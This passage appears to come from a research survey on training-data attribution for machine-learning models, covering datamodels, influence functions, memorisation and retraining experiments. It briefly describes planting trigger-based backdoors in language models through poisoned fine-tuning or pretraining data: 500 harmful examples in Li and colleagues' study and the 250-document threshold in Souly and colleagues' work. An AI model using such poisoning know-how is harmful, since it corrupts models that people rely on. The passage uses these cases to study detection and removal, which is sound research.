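A datamodel is a regression that predicts a model's output from a list of the examples it trained on. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For each test image, they recorded the margin by which every classifier preferred the correct label to the best wrong one. They then fitted

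$$\text{predicted margin} = w_0 + \sum_{j} w_j \, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the classifier trained on image $j$ and 0 if it did not. Each weight $w_j$ estimates how much including image $j$ changes the margin. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero, since few training images should matter for any one prediction.

The weights measure much the same thing as counterfactual influence, but the regression can also subtract the effects of other examples. In the earlier table of eight models, the influence of document B on document A had a standard error of 0.10. A regression that predicts accuracy on A from the presence of both documents gives the same estimate, close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.04.

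The predicted margins correlated above 0.99 with the true averages on new random halves. Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to choose training images to remove. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen this way, or 0.4% of the data, was enough to make retrained models get the answer wrong.

A linear datamodel can still badly underestimate the effect of removing every copy of a text. Suppose a text has five copies and a model can recall it after training on any one of them. A regression fitted on random halves of the training data gives each copy a weight of about 0.06, so it predicts that removing all five will lower recall by 0.31, when recall actually falls from 1 to 0. Testing the regression on new random halves would hardly reveal the error, because only one in 32 of those halves lacks all five copies.

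The other limitation is the number of runs, because nobody could train a large language model 300,000 times. Each small classifier took 17 seconds to train on one processor, so training all 300,000 took about 59 processor-days.

Researchers can, however, train fewer models on random halves of the data to test estimates that need less computation. They add up a method's scores for the examples in each half and check how closely the ranking of these totals matches the ranking of the retrained models' outputs. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small (124 million weights) on about 233,000 blocks of Wikipedia text. The rank correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for LoRIF (the paper's own method, which compresses the gradients) and 0.06 for plain gradient comparison, so the curvature term matters. EK-FAC took 20 hours to score the data for 487 test texts. LoRIF took under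 five minutes once it had stored 511 gibibytes of compressed gradients.

### Simulating a training run

Influence functions and linear datamodels both add up the effects of separate examples, so neither can represent an example whose effect depends on what the model has already learned. Guu and colleagues built a simulator, Simfluence, to allow for this. It predicts the loss on one test example after every training step. With one training example per step, the prediction is

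$$L_t = A_i\, L_{t-1} + B_i$$

where $i$ is the example used at step $t$, and $A_i$ and $B_i$ are numbers fitted to earlier runs. Suppose two training examples each have $A = 0.5$ and $B = 0$. If the loss starts at 100, the example that comes first lowers it to 50 and the other lowers it to 25. Whichever comes later has the smaller effect, which an additive score cannot express.

These diminishing returns capture redundancy only roughly. If the two examples were exact copies and one was enough, the loss would fall to 50 and stay there. If they taught different things, it might well fall to 25. Simfluence has no term for overlap between particular examples, so with these values it predicts 25 in both cases.

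Guu and colleagues tested their simulator, Simfluence, on fine-tuning. For each task they did 32 runs, used 22 to fit and tune the simulator, and compared its predictions with the other 10. When only a small set of added weights was trained, the predicted and actual final losses had a rank correlation of 0.89 on both tasks they tried. TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons from saved checkpoints, reached at most 0.47. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, Simfluence's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

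These correlations compare test examples with one another, not training examples. A question that is hard in every run raises the correlation even if the simulator has learned nothing about which training examples matter. The correlations therefore show that Simfluence can forecast a run, but they are only indirect evidence that it can predict the effect of removing training examples. Simfluence also needs past runs that include each training example at least twice, preferably 20 times or more, which rules out most large-scale pretraining.

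Language models can now forecast training runs without a simulator fitted to the examples. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 682 real runs. They gave the models the first 20% of a run's curve, along with its settings, a description and some of its code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. Repeating the last observed value would score 0, and a perfect forecast would score 1. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

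The most relevant test for counterfactual simulation used pairs of runs that differed in a code change, which took effect only after the first 20% of training that the forecasters observed. Two of the language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked all 36 pairs correctly from a description of the change, while picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was correct 46% of the time. The forecasters therefore had useful knowledge of how a change to the training procedure affects a run. But no method reliably identified runs that would later fail, and forecasting a whole run's loss is much easier than forecasting the effect of one document. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a single exposure to a document changed the loss on that document by about 0.02 nats per token, and the effect on a run's overall loss would be far smaller.

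### Exact rankings that disagree

Two methods might rank the training examples differently even if both are accurate. Li and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier of clothing images whose loss has a single minimum, so they could compute each counterfactual almost exactly. They then varied one part of the counterfactual question at a time: the behaviour, the change to the data or the training process.

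Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The last column converts $\tau$ into the share of pairs of training examples that both rankings put in the same order.

| Part that differed | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, or margin over the best wrong label | 0.747 | 87% |
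| Behaviour | Loss, or raw score of the correct label | 0.408 | 70% |
| Change to the data | Removing an example, or giving it very slightly more weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Change to the data | Removing an example, or giving it much more weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training process | One further training step, or five | 0.957 | 98% |
| Training process | One further training step, or finding the new minimum | 0.043 | 52% |

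The raw score and the loss disagree because an example can raise the score of the correct label while raising a wrong label's score even more. The last row compares gradient methods that leave out the curvature with those that include it, the two most common types. Over the whole ranking, they agree barely more often than chance, although their top 5% still share 38% of examples.

Disagreement between two methods is therefore evidence of error only if both are used to answer the same question. When Li and colleagues held the question fixed, they still found approximation errors, which grew with the size of the change.

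In a small neural network, the rankings from removing examples were unrelated to those from giving them more weight ($\tau$ between −0.05 and 0.06). The two calculations also implied opposite directions of effect for about nine in ten examples. A likely cause is the convergence problem that Bae and colleagues described. If the network was not fully trained, both calculations mostly measured the effect of further training, which goes in the same direction whether an example is removed or given more weight.

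The choice of behaviour also matters in practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when the prompt contained a particular trigger in a particular context. They ranked the data with TracIn, using the model's score for the wrong answer as the behaviour, and removed the top 10%. After retraining, the trigger worked 5% of the time instead of 81%, about as rarely as when they removed all 500 harmful examples. TracIn found the harmful examples much less reliably when the behaviour was the average loss over the whole response, because the answer is a small part of a response that also contains an explanation, and averaging dilutes it.

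### Noise in the leave-one-out standard

Researchers commonly judge influence estimates by their correlation with leave-one-out results. But the results themselves contain noise, since two runs on identical data produce different models. Even a perfect estimate would then have a correlation below 1, with a maximum of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + s^2/n}}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true effects across examples, $s^2$ is the variance of the difference between a pair of runs, and $n$ is the number of pairs per example. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.05. With one pair of runs per example, a perfect estimate would reach a correlation of only about 0.20. With 50 pairs it would reach about 0.82.

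Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should explain this randomness too. In their account, a data set determines a distribution of possible models, and each training run draws one model from it. Removing an example changes that distribution, though not necessarily its average. In a small regression problem, they found a data point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Removing a rare sentence could plausibly have the same effect. If it is the only text that answers some question, models trained without it might each give a different answer.

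The LoRIF team ran an unusually careful leave-one-out check. They chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the sequences and 50 more times, leaving out a different chosen sequence each time, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and data order. Removing a sequence left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight, so every later batch stayed the same.

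For each of 487 test texts, they ranked the 50 sequences by measured effect, averaged over the seeds, and compared this with the estimated ranking. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. The estimates are informative about single removals, but a researcher who used them to decide which of two sequences mattered more would often be wrong.

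It is hard to say how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from errors in the estimates. Using 50 seeds reduces the noise in the measured effects but doesn't remove it, and comparing the effects measured with two separate sets of 25 seeds would show how much remains. The reported confidence interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, accounts only for variation in the choice of test texts. A different set of 50 training sequences could have given a different result.

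Removing groups of highly ranked examples has much clearer effects. In a separate experiment on the full set of 233,000 blocks, the LoRIF team removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked quarter for each of ten test texts. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by 13.1 when they removed the highest quarter and fell by 4.2 when they removed the lowest. Both groups were the same size, so the difference must come from which blocks were removed.

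### Retraining without the top-ranked sentences

The most useful test for rare patterns combines an influence ranking with filtered-corpus training. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai and colleagues applied this test to the same 15 grammatical patterns and Wikipedia corpus as Patil and colleagues. They wanted to find the indirect evidence for each pattern without guessing in advance what it might be.

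The researchers first needed a suitable behaviour. Accuracy on minimal pairs will not work, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and its gradient is then zero. They used the loss

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $m$ is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. The gradient of this loss is largest for pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, so the ranking favours sentences that support weak preferences.

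They scored all 2.4 million training sentences for each pattern, set aside those that Patil and colleagues' filters identified as containing the pattern, and removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest. They then retrained with the same initial weights and data order, and tested the new model on minimal pairs that they had not used for the ranking. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and word frequencies.

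Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns, in each of five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Vocabulary alone does not explain it, since removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test pairs lowered accuracy less. The sentences' general usefulness does not explain it either, since removing one pattern's evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points relative to the original model, but on the others by a median of only 0.3.

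For the five patterns with enough instances, removing the top-ranked indirect evidence did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. This doesn't show that indirect evidence is generally stronger, because the direct sentences were a random sample and many others like them stayed in the corpus, while the indirect ones were the most influential the method could find.

These results show that the models' preferences depended causally on each group of 60,000 sentences, even with the direct evidence still in the corpus. They do not show that every sentence in a group mattered or that the sentences within it were ranked correctly. Some of the sentences may also be instances of the pattern that the filter missed. Influence rankings favour direct evidence, so any missed instances would tend to rank near the top.

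The largest drops in score mostly came from patterns that the original models had not learned well, including one on which they scored 31%, where guessing gives 50%. A further fall from below chance shows that the model's preference changed, not that it lost a grammatical ability, as with the questions in Sindlinger and colleagues' study.

The method still improves on testing one hypothesis at a time, because the researchers could examine the group after showing that it mattered. Its sentences met at least some of the structural conditions in a pattern's filter at a median of 4.7 times the random group's rate, but their vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test pairs. This supports Misra and Mahowald's conclusion that models learn a construction partly from related ones.

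### What the top-ranked examples contain

Sindlinger and colleagues checked the rankings against models they had already trained with and without four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. For each test item that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, they checked whether the ten training sentences ranked most influential contained the removed pattern or fact.

They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct test sentence minus that on the incorrect one, to cancel whatever the two had in common. The table gives the best result among three influence methods, for models trained on the largest corpora.

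| Removed pattern or fact | Share of the top ten that contained it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | Up to 86% |
| Questions with "which" | Up to 51% |
| Words like "anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | Up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Up to 26% |

A simple word search did better for reflexives, where all of its top ten results contained the pattern. The task was easy for a word search because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself".

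The low figures for facts are much better than chance. If ten sentences out of 5 million mention both names in a fact, a random top ten would almost never include one of them. The figures may also understate how well the methods work. The removal results suggested that many of the facts the filtered model lost may have disappeared through ordinary variation between runs, and for those facts the methods had no removed sentence to find.

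For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences under one method mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these could have influenced the model's answers. If a model answers partly by favouring common places, sentences that mention Paris do affect how often it answers "Paris". Others ranked highly because of the method itself. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

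This study supports the claim that highly ranked sentences are often relevant to the behaviour, in ways that vary from pattern to pattern. It does not show how much those sentences mattered, because the researchers did not retrain without them. A top-ranked sentence that lacks the pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "himself" to "the boy". In Dai and colleagues' rankings, most of the top 60,000 sentences for every pattern were indirect evidence, and retraining showed that they mattered.

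Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, help explain why facts are hard to trace. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but when each fact appeared in 50, only 45% of its top 50 were right. For TRAK, which compresses gradients, the figure fell from about 90% to below 10%.

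Part of this decline may not be an error, because removing one of 50 documents that state a fact probably changes almost nothing, as with near-duplicates. Even exact leave-one-out scores might not distinguish those documents from unrelated text.

Yu and colleagues also identified the loss as a cause. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$. When $p = 0.99$, this factor is 0.01, so the token hardly contributes to the document's score. A model predicts text it has memorised with great confidence, so standard influence scores can be lowest for the tokens it memorised best. Replacing the loss with $-\ln[p/(1-p)]$ removes the factor. Making this change and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate collection of real facts, the new loss alone also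 made the rankings better at predicting the results of retraining.

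## From a difference between models to a mechanism, and from small models to large

Suppose a researcher removes "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, retrains, and finds what Misra and Mahowald found, that the pass rate on new phrases falls from about 70% to 47%. It is tempting to conclude that language models learn rare constructions partly from instances and partly from related grammar. That conclusion needs five premises:

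1. The perturbation changed every instance of the pattern.
2. It changed nothing else that matters to the result.
3. The measured behaviour depends on the pattern.
4. The result holds for other patterns.
5. The result holds for other models.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) sorts assumptions like these into categories borrowed from the social sciences. Complete removal and a suitable test fall under construct validity, meaning that the change and the measurement match the ones in the research question. The absence of other changes falls under internal validity, and the last two premises under external validity. Statistical validity comes before all of them, since the difference has to exceed the noise between runs.

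### Objections and replies

The first premise is almost never strictly true, because no one can prove that a search found every instance. But missed instances make a removal look less harmful than it was, so they cast doubt only on the 47%, not on the fall of 23 points. Leaving in 100, 300 or 1,000 of the real instances would be a more direct check than Misra and Mahowald's scrambled phrases. If the pass rate barely changes between leaving in none and leaving in 300, a few hundred missed instances are unlikely to explain the 47%.

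The second premise is harder to defend, because deleting a sentence also removes its vocabulary, its subject matter and anything else the model would have learned from it. Researchers usually respond by comparing the targeted removal with the removal of other sentences matched for length and word frequency, or by editing only the few tokens that make up the pattern. Both help a good deal, but a control may still differ in properties that nobody thought to match.

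As for the third, a model can pass a test without knowing the pattern, or fail it for an unrelated reason, such as never having trained on the word "himself". The best way to guard against this is to use a test on which the rival explanations predict different results, as Misra and Mahowald did with four damaged versions of each phrase.

Researchers also choose patterns they can find, and whatever makes a pattern easy to find may also affect how models learn it. Results varied widely among the 15 patterns that Patil and colleagues tried. If researchers drew patterns at random from a stated list, their average result would estimate the average for the whole list. Alternatively, they could claim only that a model *can* learn a construction without examples of it, which one well-controlled case is enough to show.

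The objection to the last premise is that models differ in more than size. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how training produces behaviour, cites evidence that internal mechanisms can vary with the random seed, and that models can then behave differently in unusual cases. The obvious response is to repeat the experiment across seeds and sizes, but this only covers sizes that someone can afford to train.

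### The same difference by different paths

Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that the removed text affected the behaviour. The instances of "a beautiful five days" could have raised the pass rate by 23 points in several ways. The model might store phrases and compare new ones with them. The instances might have strengthened a general rule about treating quantities as single things. Or they might have changed what the model learned from later text.

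A difference of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose a model has both a stored copy of a sentence and general knowledge that would produce the same words. A model trained without the sentence can still produce them from general knowledge, so the output doesn't change, yet the original model might have used the stored copy. Similarly, the original model didn't need to see the enzyme sentence in training to produce it, but it could still be reciting a stored copy.

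To identify the mechanism, one has to find the parts of the network that produce the behaviour and intervene on them. Comparing the two models' weights isn't enough, because weights can change a lot without a matching change in what the model does.

### Looking for memorised paragraphs

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to find a mechanism in a small open model, GPT-Neo 125M. The researchers found 442 paragraphs whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly when given the first 50. The gradients for these paragraphs were concentrated in lower layers than the gradients for paragraphs it could not reproduce. One attention head, a component that draws information from earlier tokens, stood out, and it attended mostly to the rarest words in the opening. The researchers suggest that the model may use a paragraph's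 rare words as a signature to look it up.

They then tried to make the model forget the paragraphs by adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as adjusting all the weights, while adjusting a random 0.1% failed. Changing these weights can therefore disrupt the recitation, but this doesn't show that they store the text, since recitation could also depend on weights that don't store it. The study also had no model trained without the paragraphs for comparison, and many of the paragraphs were website boilerplate such as newsletter sign-up forms.

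Huang, Yang and Potts did have such a comparison. In their insertion experiments, they copied internal activity between models, so that part of the computation behind a memorised passage came from another model. According to Biderman and colleagues' summary, over half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on general language-modelling components. This is a reason to doubt that a memorised passage is stored in its own part of the network.

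### Separating memorisation by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a property shared by memorised texts, rather than a location in the model. They chose the curvature of the loss, which influence functions also use. The loss on a single memorised text has high curvature in some directions in weight space, because a small change to the weights can spoil exact recall.

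*Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own work, explains that averaging over many texts reverses which directions in weight space look curved and which look flat. If only one text in 1,000 depends on a direction, with a curvature of 100, the average curvature in that direction is 0.1. If all 1,000 texts depend on another direction, each with a curvature of 1, the average is 1. Directions that serve particular memories therefore look flatter than directions that serve shared structure.

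To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded what went into each weight matrix $W$ and the gradients that came back at its output. Let $v_j$ be the principal directions of the inputs, with strengths $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ those of the gradients, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

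K-FAC, the method from which EK-FAC developed, approximates the average curvature along component $(i,j)$ as $\lambda_i \mu_j$. In three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept the most curved components until they had 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

Before the edit, the model recited almost all of a set of memorised training sequences. Afterwards it recited 3.4% of those held back for testing, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. After a rival method that trained the model to forget particular sequences, it still recited 6.0% of the sequences and 60.0% of the quotations. Some other abilities suffered much more than others.

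| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem the edited model reasoned exactly as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Rarer kinds of fact also suffered more. Accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original, while the most frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. (The ordering by frequency is approximate and comes from a different model.)

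A similar experiment on image classifiers had a cleaner definition of memorisation. The researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels, which a model can only memorise. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images, up from 10.5%.

I think the image result is the stronger evidence, because recalling a random label can't be mistaken for reconstructing it. The language sequences counted as memorised because the model reproduced them, and the enzyme sentence would also have counted. Curvature may not be essential to the effect. A simpler edit, which removes the weakest directions of the weight matrices without using any data, left 3.0% of the sequences and 17.5% of the quotations memorised in the same model, though it did clearly worse on the quotations in a smaller one. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge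 that a flat direction could contain precise, sophisticated mechanisms instead of memories, which might be why arithmetic suffers.

### Joining the two kinds of experiment

A researcher could apply the curvature edit to both the IN and OUT models for a passage. Suppose the loss on the passage is 1.9 nats per token for the IN models and 2.4 for the OUT models, and that the edit raises these to 2.5 and 2.6. Training on the passage lowered the loss by 0.5 nats before the edit and by only 0.1 after it, which suggests that most of the benefit depended on the flat components. If the difference had stayed at 0.5, the IN models must have stored what they learned outside those components. The researcher would still need a control edit that does equal damage to ordinary text, since any damage might shrink the gap.

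The edit would first have to become more precise, because it raised the 7B model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.04 to 22.84, a loss increase of about 0.18 nats per token. That is eight times the average gain Banaei and colleagues measured from one exposure to a document.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) connect curvature to the counterfactual definition more directly in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, which studies models that generate images from noise. They measure how sharply the loss changes with the image, not with the weights. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the curvature of a model trained *without* an image helps bound how much including it would change the model's chance of generating it. In the finished model, curvature could signal that memorisation had begun, but an image's curvature did not predict how often the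 model copied it.

The closest work in language models starts from the mechanism. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they raise the probability of "B". The researchers used influence functions to find the training samples that most affected these heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form, either repeating up to 10% of the samples or preventing the models from learning from them. Blocking the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form faster. Doing the same to random samples had little effect.

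The models' ability to use patterns in their prompts rose and fell along with the heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability. But the models could also have learned the two separately from the influential samples, many of which were highly repetitive code and markup. Telling these explanations apart would require restoring or disabling the heads inside the retrained models and checking whether the ability changed too.

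No study of a naturally occurring rare pattern has yet taken all three steps: removing the pattern's sentences from the training data, identifying what changed inside the network, and showing that reversing this change restores the behaviour.

### Do small models predict large ones?

Most of the experiments so far used models with well under a billion weights. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large models alike. They trained models of several sizes on ten data sets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and mixtures selected to help with a particular test, and checked how well the small models' losses predicted those of models with 760 million weights.

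Small models with 57 million weights, using 175 times less computation, predicted the large models' loss very well on most tests. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the large models' loss that the small models' loss accounts for, was 0.99 on the web text collection C4, 0.97 on two other tests and 0.89 on the Pile, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Models of 40 million weights also predicted poorly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Small models could be useful predictors even when their answers were no better than guesses, which is another reason to measure loss as well as accuracy.

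These correlations were measured for much bigger changes to the data than removing a rare pattern. Suppose the large models' losses vary across the ten data sets with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. An $R^2$ of 0.99 then leaves unexplained variation of $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.03$ nats, which is more than the effect of one exposure in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. Small models could therefore predict the effect of swapping Wikipedia for books almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting the effect of a single document. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that the correlation for individual test items was high for most items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but much less consistent in SQuAD.

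The learning rate of the small run also affects whether its results hold for larger models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model of 125 million weights on two versions of a web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly raising the learning rate reversed which version performed better. With a very small learning rate, the ranking of 23 data sets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models of 1 billion weights. For rare patterns, however, a very small learning rate might suppress the effect under study, because Lesci and colleagues found that models memorise less at lower learning rates.

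*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that small models fail on rare material in particular. The researchers inserted artificial tasks into the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. One task, comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 times per batch to once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could also compare pairs of tokens that they had not trained on.

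Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues trace this to interference. Between two encounters with a rare task, training on common text overwrites what a small model learned from the first. A larger model keeps some of it and builds on it at the next encounter. When the researchers kept the task's overall frequency the same but grouped its instances into larger batches with longer gaps between them, the models learned the task less well. Updates from ordinary text often happened to point along the task's direction in the model with 20 million weights, but were almost independent of it in the model with 1 billion.

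If removing a rare pattern makes no difference to a small model, that model may never have learned the pattern, and the same removal could matter to a larger one. Patterns of memorisation sometimes carry over between model sizes, as Lesci and colleagues found for the larger Pythia models, but their finding was for groups of texts. Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem how to predict, without training a large model, which *particular* sequences it will memorise.

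### Models too costly to train twice

Developers of the largest models can still run some experiments on them. The most informative is to choose at random, before training, which texts to insert, as in Hubble, and use the texts left out as the control group within a single run. This measures average effects at full scale, but not what the model learned from text already in the training data. It also assumes that inserting one text doesn't affect the model's behaviour on another. König and colleagues call this assumption strained, because all the texts change the same weights, and say that researchers have given it little attention. Wei and colleagues' comparison of separate and combined insertions is the kind of evidence needed to test it.

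Researchers can use saved checkpoints to make before-and-after comparisons or to resume training on altered data. Resuming shows only the pattern's effect from that point on. If the pattern occurred throughout the earlier data, the checkpoint has already learned from it, so the pattern is missing only from the later part of the "removed" model's training.

Fine-tuning takes the least computation and can show how easily a finished model learns something new. But it usually makes several passes through a small data set, so fine-tuning experiments tend to overestimate how much private data a pretrained model would leak, according to König and colleagues. Fine-tuning also can't show what the model would have been like without a pattern it learned in pretraining.

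### From rare patterns to common ones

Most of what a language model does depends on common patterns, so it would be useful to extend the results to them. The difficulty is that contributions may stop adding up. Suppose a model's performance on a pattern after $n$ examples is

$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n + 1000}$$

which rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. The table compares the effect of removing all the examples together with the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, calculated from the slope of the curve.

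| Examples in the training data | Effect of removing all | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The effects of removing examples one at a time add up to almost the full effect of removing them together when there are ten examples, but to almost none of it when there are a million, for much the same reason that copies of a text hide each other's effects. Extrapolating from single removals in the larger case would therefore lead someone to conclude that the model hardly depended on the examples.

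The error can also go the other way if a model needs a minimum number of examples before it learns a rule. Removing or adding one example may then have no effect, even though the examples together have a large one. Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, behaved somewhat like this. Different examples can also interfere with or support one another, as the studies of related grammar suggest, and then no curve in $n$ alone would describe their effect.

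Induction heads are a real case of a common pattern with many overlapping sources. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total estimated influence, yet models trained without them eventually developed heads about as strong as those in other models. The heads began to form even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of samples. The influential samples changed how soon the heads appeared, but the rest of the data was enough to produce them. An experimenter who checked only midway through training would have thought the influential samples indispensable, although removing them had almost no effect on the finished models.

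For common patterns, varying the number of examples therefore makes more sense than removing single ones. Researchers could train models on all, a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of a pattern's instances, and test each model throughout training. The resulting curve would show where the instances' contributions stop being additive. Only the smallest fractions, which leave few instances, would resemble the experiments on rare patterns.
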